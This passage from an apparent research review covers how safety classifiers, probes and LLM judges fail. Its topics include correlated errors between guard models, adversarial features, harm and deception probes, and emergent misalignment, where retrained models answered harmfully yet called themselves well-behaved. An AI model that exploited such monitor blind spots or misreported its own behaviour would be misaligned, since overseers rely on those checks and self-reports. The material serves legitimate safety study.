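Suppose two violence filters each classify 900 of 1,000 texts correctly. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect both to be right on 810 texts and both wrong on 10, so the chance agreement is 0.82. If they are actually both wrong on 50 texts, they are both right on 850, and the observed agreement is 0.90. Then κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Goel and colleagues extended this formula to questions with several options, where two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. Their version also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option.

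Among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, to avoid counting pairs in which a company had derived one model from the other. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on both leaderboards, but more accurate models shared more wrong answers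 even after the researchers allowed for this. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them, so a customer seeking variety could have bought both without knowing how similar their errors were.

Some of these shared mistakes may be correct answers that a faulty answer key marks as wrong, and better models will agree on such answers more often. Neither result is direct evidence about safety judgements, since the questions mostly tested knowledge and reasoning and came with fixed options. Newer models have also overtaken those in both studies.

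Kim and colleagues' test with job applications is closer to moderation because it has no answer key. Twenty models rated how well applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the same pairs by hand to check whether different models departed from the human rating in the same direction. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these departures was about 0.65. Some of this is probably due to careless human ratings, which would make every model appear to err in the same direction. Still, we would expect such a correlation if models had converged on a standard of their own. Kim and colleagues also cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that language models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's answers did.

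### When one model checks another

Companies increasingly use one model to grade or filter the output of another. This works best when the checker's blind spots are different. If a filter misses 1% of violent texts and a second filter also misses 1%, independent mistakes would let through one violent text in 10,000. The actual rate is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) · P(second misses, given that the first missed).

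If the second filter misses half of the texts that got past the first, one violent text in 200 gets through, fifty times as many as if the filters' misses were independent. The second filter would still miss only 1% of violent texts when tested alone, so nobody would notice the problem without testing the two together.

Adding more models may help less than expected. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants were rejected by all 20 firms, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently at random. Many of them were presumably a poor match for the job, but any good applicants among them got no interview. Similarly, a harmful text could pass a whole series of filters if their models share a blind spot.

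Shared mistakes also distort grading when one model judges another. A judge will mark a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer itself. In Kim and colleagues' data, judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family. In one example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine judges in that study gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

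Goel and colleagues found a similar drawback when one model labels training data for another. Larger models learned more from a smaller model's labels on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before this training. These are correlations, and the researchers note that proving causation would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

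Disagreement between models is still useful for finding mistakes. If two guard models differ on 4% of texts, at least one of them must be wrong on 2% or more, whatever the correct labels are. But both could also be wrong about any number of the remaining 96%. A company that sends only the disputed texts to human moderators will miss the mistakes its models share. To find those, the moderators also have to label a random sample of the texts on which the models agree.

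## Do models rely on features that people cannot see or name?

The agreement between language models about meaningless strings is only weak evidence that they use features matching no human concept. Image models provide clearer evidence, because a researcher can change a photograph in ways people cannot see and then measure what a network learns from the change.

### Mislabelled pictures that taught the right classes

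In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial attacks can exploit patterns that do predict the right label. Many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as aberrations caused by accidents in the training data or by the large number of pixels in a picture. Ilyas and colleagues tested their proposal on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs, cats and trucks.

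1. They trained an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. They gave each training photograph a new class, chosen either at random or by a fixed rule. Under such a rule, every dog might become a "cat".
3. They searched for a tiny change to the pixels that made the network classify the dog as a cat.
4. They labelled the altered picture "cat", although people still saw a dog.
5. They trained a new network on the altered pictures alone, then tested it on normal photographs with their correct labels.

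They did the same with part of ImageNet. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on normal photographs.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new labels at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Even 43.7% is surprisingly high under the fixed rule, because a network that learned from those pictures what dogs visibly look like would call every normal dog a cat. To score that well, the new network must have learned from the alterations, and what it learned about "cats" must also hold for normal photographs of cats.

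The random version is slightly weaker evidence because the alterations may have slightly strengthened some visible catlike features. Gabriel Goh, a critic, found that a network could gain a small amount of accuracy from this effect. The fixed rule avoids the problem because the visible features point to the wrong class.

Ilyas and colleagues call the patterns behind this result non-robust features. Let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let f(x) be the value of a feature for picture x. The feature is useful if

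E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over all pictures. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the most damaging small change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

For example, suppose a feature for pointed ears has an average score of 0.8, and tiny changes to the image can lower it only to 0.7. A faint pixel pattern has an average score of 0.5, but tiny changes can push it to −0.5, where it predicts the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features and doesn't favour the ears just because people can see them.

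The researchers also tried to remove the non-robust features. They rebuilt each training picture to keep mainly the features used by a network they had trained to resist attacks. An ordinary network trained on the rebuilt pictures classified normal photographs well and had some resistance to attack. When they rebuilt the pictures from an ordinary network's features instead, a network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance. So the weakness depends on the training data as well as on how networks learn.

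Non-robust features could also explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the relabelled pictures. The types that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples, as we would expect if they and the original network tended to pick up the same faint patterns.

Some adversarial attacks don't directly use such features. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify normal pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls attacks of this kind "adversarial bugs" and argues that the original theory doesn't account for them.

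Non-robust features come close to the definition of an alien concept, since they help a network predict and people can't see them. However, the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs. A pattern might predict "cat" in those collections because of how people took or processed the pictures, and fail on photographs from elsewhere. The experiment proves that the pattern exists in the data, but the pattern may have nothing to do with cats.

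Ilyas and colleagues also concluded that as long as a model relies on such features, an explanation that makes sense to people will leave out part of what the model uses.

### When ordinary features interfere

A rival explanation needs no invisible patterns, only superposition. Because the features' directions overlap, a later part of the network that reads feature j from the activations h gets

v_j · h = a_j + Σ aᵢ (v_j · vᵢ), summed over every other feature i.

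Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, and aᵢ is how active the feature is. The sum is interference from other features.

As an invented example, suppose the direction for injury overlaps by 0.1 with the directions for 30 unrelated features. A normal passage fully activates one or two of them, which adds at most 0.2 to the injury reading. An attacker who activates all 30 to a strength of 0.2 adds 0.6. An attacker could also hide an injury by activating features that overlap negatively. Even if every feature were a human concept, the attack would look like noise because the features are otherwise unrelated.

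Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested how packing features together affects vulnerability to attack, using toy networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. When features occurred more rarely, the networks packed more of them in and became easier to attack, apart from one dip where features had settled into opposite pairs. Conversely, training the networks to resist attacks reduced the packing. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the resistant one.

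Nobody knows how to change superposition directly in a realistic network, so Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence from such networks. They trained a second network to rebuild the activations of ResNet18, an image model, from a small number of features. The rebuilt activations were more accurate for versions of ResNet18 that resisted attacks, which suggests that those versions have less superposition. A strong attack also raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351.

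To explain the relabelling result, Gorton and Lewis propose that the alterations contain interfering mixtures of features useful for recognising cats, and that the new network learns from these mixtures. This would require different networks to arrange their features in similar ways. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found one reason why they might.

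The experiments used small networks that had to choose the class with the most evidence, so the correct answer was always known, even after an attack. When features occurred independently, networks with different random starting points arranged them differently, and an attack on one network fooled another only 5% of the time. When all the features followed one pattern of occurring together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred. The directions of the attacks closely matched the theory's predictions, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

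The theory predicts that an attack on an image model will also change the scores of classes it was not meant to affect. For example, an attack that made a model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between class directions to predict the changes for all classes except the two that the attack was meant to affect. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when they squeezed the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions.

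The strongest result therefore comes from a model whose bottleneck cut its accuracy on normal pictures from 89.3% to 58.7%. But compression can also occur without such a bottleneck. A heavier penalty on large parameters reduced the number of dimensions actually used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but not that it is the only cause.

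The two explanations can both be true, and the relabelling experiment alone can't distinguish them. If interference causes a violence classifier's errors, the model may have the right concept while unrelated features distort how the classifier reads it, whereas if non-robust features are the cause, the classifier uses evidence that no human moderator would recognise. It is also unclear how interference would change with scale. In the toy networks, vulnerability depended on the ratio of classes to dimensions, and a larger model has more dimensions but probably more features too.

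### Texture and shape

People can see some of the features that image models use, but they rely on different ones themselves. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with only 22% for ResNet-50, a common image network.

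Larger models have come much closer to people on this test. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported 87% for a model of that size. The model was also trained on billions of images, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from size and how much from data. A high score doesn't require a large model either, since Geirhos and colleagues had already raised the much smaller ResNet-50 to 81% by training it on pictures repainted in random artistic styles.

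In models that combine images with language, the wording of a request can affect which visual cue the model uses. In *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues moved the share of answers based on shape rather than texture between 49% and 72% by changing only the wording, so the model evidently had information about both cues. None of the models they tested chose shape as often as people do.

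A high score for shape doesn't rule out reliance on features people cannot see, because the test compares only two visible cues. A model could classify an image by the cat's outline rather than the elephant skin and still respond to a faint pattern of pixels that an attacker adds.

### Splitting a language model's activations

Nobody can alter a word as imperceptibly as a pixel, so researchers usually look for unfamiliar features in language models by studying the activations. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once:

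h ≈ b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each f is a feature's direction, and each a is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any one input. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what the texts have in common.

Some of these features are odd but easy to explain. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe one feature for the first digit of a page range in an academic citation and another for the variable that counts down in a code loop. Few people would list these among their concepts, but anyone can understand them from a one-sentence description.

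Anthropic found evidence that larger models have more abstract features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku found the opposite of "small" in several languages. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. Later experiments showed that this sharing affects answers. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" appeared among its internal representations. When they replaced "big" with "long", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

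A feature that works in many languages can't depend on the spelling of one word, so it should help a classifier recognise an attack described in an unusual language. But working in many languages doesn't show that the feature covers the same cases as a human concept, because a model could also reuse a non-human concept in every language.

Results on how easily people can name units are less encouraging. OpenAI's *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe what activated each neuron of GPT-2 XL, then to predict the neuron's activity from that description. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more, where 1 means perfect prediction, and neurons in larger models tended to score worse.

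The same seems to be true of image models. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel showed people pictures that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. Across nine models, neither a larger model nor more training data made the units easier to understand. No newer model was easier than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which Olah had found so readable. If interpretability rose up to that model, as in Olah's curve, they found no sign that it kept rising.

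Both of these studies examined individual units, and superposition can make one unit respond to several unrelated things. A poor description may therefore mean that a unit mixes human concepts. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these mixtures. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported that its autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the Claude 3 Sonnet activations it studied, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. This remainder could contain noise, features too rare for the autoencoder to learn, structure that doesn't fit a sum of directions, or alien concepts. We can't infer from its size how many alien concepts it contains, if any.

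### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues approached the problem from the other side, by looking for everything a model was ready to say. For each token, a word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, they worked out which change in the activations would make the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts, so that the result would reflect a general readiness to use the word and not its role in one sentence. They call the tool the Jacobian lens, after the matrix of derivatives it uses:

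J = E[∂h_final / ∂h],

where h is the activations at some layer and h_final is the activations at the last one, at the same position or a later one.

Gurnee and colleagues asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such replacements changed the answer as intended 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

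These verbalizable representations make up a small part of the activations. About 25 were active at once, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. At most about 15% of sparse autoencoder features aligned with them. Most of the other features concerned syntax and bookkeeping.

The remaining 90% may still represent concepts that people can name. Gurnee and colleagues also extracted the model's representations of ordinary concepts by asking it to talk about them. Only 6–7% of the variance in a typical representation was verbalizable by their definition, so even a concept with a name is represented mostly outside the part that drives speech. Swapping the verbalizable part between concepts brought the new concept into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger remainder.

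A model can also use a property without having its name ready. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of equal length, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no number appeared in the lens. When somebody asked how long a line was, the number appeared in the lens and the model answered with it. People similarly follow rules of grammar without thinking of their names.

These hidden computations matter for classifiers because some classification doesn't seem to need the verbalizable part. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest contents of that part, the model became much worse at questions that required multi-step reasoning, but it remained almost as good at judging the sentiment of a text, telling whether a sentence was acceptable English and picking the odd one out. They did not test safety judgements. But if a guard model reaches quick verdicts in the same way,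 its explanation of a verdict may describe concepts that had little effect on it.

Another experiment showed that the two parts of the activations can conflict. Researchers gave the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python. The word "Python" became much more active in one part, while a probe on the other part still showed that the code wasn't Python. Nobody has published a version of this test in which the model is told to imagine that a stabbing is a dance, but it would show which part a safety probe should use.

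The lens covers only concepts that the vocabulary expresses in a single token, so "blackmail" appeared only as "black". An experimental extension that used short phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in Haiku 4.5, but it rescaled the activations first, so the 31% isn't directly comparable with the 10%. How much of a model people can put into words depends partly on how long the descriptions can be.

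At some positions, the lens produced words that made no sense to the researchers. They couldn't tell whether the cause was noise, a concept without a one-word name, or real content they had failed to recognise. If a model has concepts that people can't readily learn, some of these words may reflect them.

### New words for machine concepts

If people lack a word for something a model represents, they could invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that this is necessary because people and machines divide the world into different concepts. People could use a new word to teach a machine a precise human concept or to refer to one of the machine's concepts. The word should be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be informative.

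They demonstrated the idea with two new words, one that controlled the length of a language model's answers and one that made its answers more varied. Both work as instructions, but people already understand length and variety, so nobody learned a machine concept from either word.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues taught a model new words from examples of the behaviour each word stood for, changing only the new words' representations. They then asked the model what the words meant and tested whether using its explanations in new requests produced the same behaviour. Some explanations worked even though they seemed to people unrelated to the concept. The researchers call these "machine-only synonyms".

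A machine-only synonym is limited evidence that the model's concepts have different boundaries from people's, since the model treats two expressions as alike and people don't. It also shows that an explanation can produce the right behaviour in the model and still mislead a person who reads it. The experiment used behaviours people already recognise, such as flattery or short answers, so it doesn't show that people can learn an alien concept from a new word. The best test of that would use a skill in which machines surpass people, such as chess.

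### Counting the features that nobody has named

Published lists of features are full of recognisable things, but the bias towards features with human names makes them poor evidence that models have few alien concepts. Let a be the true share of alien features, p the chance that researchers list an alien feature and q the chance that they list a nameable one. The share of alien features in the published list is then

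a · p / (a · p + (1 − a) · q).

Suppose a model has 1,000 features and half of them are alien. If researchers list 80% of the nameable features and 2% of the alien ones, the list has 400 nameable features and 10 alien ones. About 2.4% of the listed features are alien, compared with 50% of the model's features. If researchers never list a feature they can't name, the list will contain no alien features, however many the model has.

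A fairer count would use a random sample of features, including those that nobody could label. It would also have to weight each feature by its effect on the model's answers, because one feature that determines whether a text is blocked matters more than many unlabelled features that change nothing.

Even that count would be only an upper limit, since a feature can lack a name for ordinary reasons. The autoencoder may have merged two human concepts or split one into fragments, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that its features may not match the divisions the model actually uses. The person labelling the feature may also have given up too soon.

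A feature can have a name and still not match a human concept. Researchers usually name a feature after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. A feature labelled "violence" because its top twenty passages all describe stabbings and shootings might also respond weakly to surgery and not at all to poisoning. A classifier built on that feature would miss poisonings and might flag surgery, and researchers couldn't predict either error from the label.

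The relabelling experiment avoided these problems because nobody had to name the features. Ilyas and colleagues made the visible features misleading and measured how much a network could still learn. Researchers could test a violence classifier in a similar way by rebuilding the model's activations from only the features that people had named, including any weak responses, and measuring how much the classifier's accuracy fell. Restoring the rest would show how much it depended on unnamed features. They would need to test unfamiliar and adversarial texts as well as normal ones, since an unnamed feature might add little to average accuracy but still determine the classifier's output in the cases that an attacker looks for.

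## Does a classifier use the human concept its model already holds?

Training a probe doesn't change the underlying model, so probes help separate the two gaps in the error inequality, one between the classifier f and the model's concept c, and the other between c and the human category h. If a model correctly classifies a request as harmful when asked directly, but a probe on its activations misses it, most of the error comes from the gap between f and c.

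### Evidence for a general concept of harm

Language models seem to represent harm in a way that carries over between collections of requests. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted a direction in the internal activations of each of 12 small models to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, using only 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and 100 ordinary instructions. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On two other collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, the average AUROC against ordinary instructions was 0.96. It was slightly higher when the harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (a running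 program). In one family, models of up to 9 billion parameters scored 0.98 to 0.99, too close to the maximum to show much of a trend with size.

Such results may reflect superficial differences between the datasets. AdvBench's requests all end in a full stop and the ordinary instructions usually don't, so a detector using only the final punctuation mark would have scored above 0.99 on those two sets. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation first, but other such differences may remain.

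The direction might also have detected the model's readiness to refuse, which is a reaction to harm and not a judgement about it. But four of the 12 models were copies from which volunteers had removed the ability to refuse, and their scores were within 0.003 of the originals'. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) pushed the activations of a harmless instruction along either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction, and the model refused in both cases. They then built a task in which the two pushes led to opposite behaviour, which shows that the model uses the information about harm.

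However, there may be no single harm direction. Llorente-Saguer derived one direction from all the words of the request and another from the last position, both at the same layer, and the two were about 73° apart. Both detected harm well, and deleting the second hardly affected detection by the first method. The harm direction a developer finds therefore depends partly on the method used.

### Narrow training that spreads

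In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a model trained further on insecure code also began to give harmful answers about subjects unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) produced it by training models on six narrow datasets, including insecure code, bad medical advice and risky financial advice. They asked each retrained model 350 questions, ten times each, and kept the most harmful answer to each. Between 65% and 97% of those answers were harmful.

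Training a model on bad medical advice can also lead it to produce hateful stereotypes, so something in the model seems to connect the two. Part of that connection probably existed before the training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations before narrow training partly predict how harmful its answer to a given question will become. The paper also describes the resulting misalignment as uneven, so the connection doesn't extend equally to every kind of harm.

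The examples may share a type of character rather than harm itself. Weckauff and colleagues discuss one account in which a model learns from its training text that someone who slips security holes into code is probably malicious in other ways too, and so it plays a malicious assistant. This is a very human way to group things, but it doesn't match the concept of harm, since a kind but badly informed assistant can recommend a fatal dose.

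The character isn't always consistent either. Three of the six models gave many harmful answers, yet every time the researchers asked them which of two AI systems they resembled, these models picked the well-behaved one. A company that monitored the models by asking them about themselves would have missed the harmful behaviour. In a preliminary look at the activations, the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular.

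*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) provides a test on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Training the model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Pushing its activations along an honesty direction taken from the model before this training lowered the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%. A direction can keep working after it has rotated, so this result does not establish the paper's conclusion that the training left the direction unrotated. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that further training rotated the direction from safe to unsafe requests by 17° to 35°, yet probes trained on the original models lost almost no accuracy on the new ones.

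In emergent misalignment, a model generalises broadly from narrow examples. Developers want safety classifiers to generalise broadly too, but they often don't. One possible reason for the difference is that further training can change how the whole model behaves, while a probe can only reweight the numbers the model already produces.

### How a linear probe learns

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model and records its activations at a chosen layer, either at one position or averaged over several. Each text becomes a long list of numbers, x. The probe gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

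score = w · x + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The most common method, logistic regression, turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and searches for the weights that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ|w|²,

where y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. The first part penalises confident mistakes, and the second keeps the weights small.

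In this formula, only the labels refer to harm. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers. The first is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, so it matches the human category. The second is +3 for questions and −3 for commands. If every harmful training example is a question and every harmless one is a command, the probe is trained only on (1, 3) and (−1, −3). Weights of (1, 0) would classify these and every later request correctly. Training instead produces weights in the ratio 1 to 3, because they separate the two groups more widely for the same total size of weights.

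With weights of (1, 3), a harmful command, (1, −3), scores 1 − 9 = −8, so the probe classifies it as harmless. A harmless question, (−1, 3), scores +8, so the probe flags it as harmful. The model's concept is perfect in this example, so all the error comes from the difference between f and c.

### Near-perfect scores on familiar requests

Something similar seems to happen in real models. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned from ordinary instructions and one of two collections of harmful requests, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out examples from the same collections. On HarmBench, which they had not seen, they caught between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests, but they correctly classified 79% to 95% of an unfamiliar set of harmless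 requests. The probes evidently called most unfamiliar requests harmless, whatever they contained.

Classifiers built on larger models did not consistently generalise better. When trained on BeaverTailsEval, the share of HarmBench requests they caught fell from 29.5% with Gemma 3 4B to 16.5% with the 27B version, and from 29.0% with Llama 3.1 8B to 13.0% with the 70B version. With Qwen2.5, the share was 10.5% at 7 billion parameters, 30.5% at 14 billion and 21.0% at 72 billion. When trained on ForbiddenQuestions, they caught no more than 7.5% with any model.

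Wang and colleagues then trained a much cruder classifier that only counts words and short word sequences. Its accuracy on familiar data was between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. If words alone can separate the training examples this well, a probe gains little in training by using anything deeper. This doesn't prove that the probe used words, because two classifiers can reach the same score using different features. The researchers therefore also edited the test requests.

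GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request with something innocent and kept the grammar, turning a request to make a bomb into one to make bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the edited requests as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded edited requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to remove the typical phrasing, the share rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also misclassified 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions as harmful, which suggests that they relied on alarming words as well as on phrasing.

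GPT-4o was instructed to edit the requests using replacement words that resembled the originals, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Some edited requests must have been strange enough to confuse any classifier, and rewording them probably also made them less strange. This may exaggerate the effect of phrasing, but it can't explain the failure on HarmBench, where the requests were unedited.

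Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe. The models classified 96.5% to 99.5% of HarmBench correctly, and almost all the harmless requests too. Llama 3.1 8B missed 0.5% of HarmBench when asked, while its BeaverTailsEval probe missed 71%. If the model's answers reflect its concept, the probe and the concept differ on between 70.5% and 71.5% of these requests, and the gap between f and c accounts for nearly all the probe's error.

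This conclusion holds for HarmBench and similar requests, which are mostly blatant. The benchmark is also public, so the models may have been trained on its requests or discussions of them. A model that answers correctly about well-known harms might still draw the line between harmful and harmless in the wrong place for subtle ones.

Many reports of successful probes don't show whether the probe uses the model's human concept. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B with three safety datasets. They tested each probe on held-out examples from its own dataset and got F1 scores (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 99%, 83% and 84%. The remaining errors could come from the probe, the model's concept or labels on which people would disagree. Even the 99% score doesn't show that the probe uses the concept, because a probe that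 had learned a quirk of the dataset would get the same score.

### Opposite results on the same benchmark

Llorente-Saguer's probes transferred to HarmBench with an AUROC of 0.96, while some of Wang and colleagues' probes caught nothing. The different measures may partly explain this gap. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas accuracy depends on a fixed threshold. Suppose a probe gives harmless requests a score of −5, familiar harmful ones +5 and unfamiliar harmful ones −1. Its AUROC for separating unfamiliar harmful requests from harmless ones is 1, but with a threshold of 0 it catches none of the unfamiliar harmful requests.

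The training data probably also matter. Llorente-Saguer trained on AdvBench, whose harmful requests are commands, as are the ordinary instructions they were compared with, so a probe could not separate the two groups by telling questions from commands. If the harmful examples in BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions are mostly questions, as the latter's name suggests, Wang and colleagues' probes could have learned the shortcut from the invented example above. This is a guess, but it fits their finding about phrasing. The choice of layer is a less likely explanation, because in their tests on three models, probes at the first, middle and last layers all caught less than half of AdvBench.

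A classifier can also have a high AUROC and still miss many harmful requests. When Llorente-Saguer allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless requests, the best method caught about 80% of the harmful ones on average, even though the average AUROC was 0.98.

Tsatsos trained probes on data in which alarming words could not separate harmful questions from harmless ones. The data came from XSTest, which pairs alarming but harmless questions with harmful ones that use the same words, such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. Probes trained on most of these pairs and tested on new types beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. The probes must therefore have used information in the activations that the simple text classifiers could not get from the words.

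The advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20 on requests from other sources. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench requests that sound harmful but are benign according to the benchmark's own moderation process. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to how harmful a request sounds. That is plausible, but nobody asked the same models directly about these requests, so this experiment can't show whether the mistake comes from the probes or from the models' concepts of harm.

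### A lie detector and a pirate

The most striking effect of scale comes from probes for deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) gave four sizes of Gemma 3 the same 1,000 factual questions under two system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), one telling the model to answer honestly and the other to answer falsely. Probes trained on the activations at the end of each answer had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size.

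Kumar then told the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child and a poet. The average AUROC rose from 0.652 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.759 for the 4-billion one, then fell to 0.609 for 12 billion and 0.485 for 27 billion, which is no better than guessing.

Kumar's explanation is that larger models follow instructions more faithfully. The training answers were all in a neutral style, so the probe could rely on small stylistic differences between honest and false answers. When told to talk like a pirate, a large model changes its style enough to remove those differences, while a small one barely changes its style and leaves some of them in place. If this is right, the probe fails because the larger model is better at following style instructions, a skill unrelated to deception.

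To test this, Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested new probes, at two model sizes, on the other four: Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic. The table shows the average AUROC on those unseen styles.

| Probe | 4B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral training, first experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Neutral training, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
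| Training with four other styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

Most of the 27B model's rise from 0.485 to 0.983 between the two experiments came with a change of layer, from 27 to 34. At layer 34, a probe trained on neutral data already reached 0.921, so varied styles added 0.062. Kumar describes the pattern as entirely an artefact of the training data. The varied data may have contributed to the choice of layer, which Kumar made while training on them, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The 4B figure also rose between experiments, and Kumar gives no reason for it.

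In the second experiment, the decline with size disappears. The two models score almost the same as each other, whether training is neutral or varied. A developer who had seen only the first experiment might have concluded that deception becomes harder to find in larger models, when the problem was how the probe was built. Kumar tested only one family of models, and repaired the probes at only two of the four sizes.

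It is also unclear whether these probes detect deception. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer although the prompt told it to lie. The probes scored these as deceptive just as reliably as the successful lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both. They apparently detect that the model has been told to deceive. Kumar thinks they may be picking up an internal intention to deceive or merely a trace of the prompt, and that the identical scores favour a trace of the prompt.

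Varying the style can't settle this, because every style came with the same two kinds of prompt. The score of 0.983 shows that the probe's outputs still agree with its labels when the style changes. If the human category is "an answer meant to mislead", the labels differ from h, so the score doesn't measure either term of the inequality.

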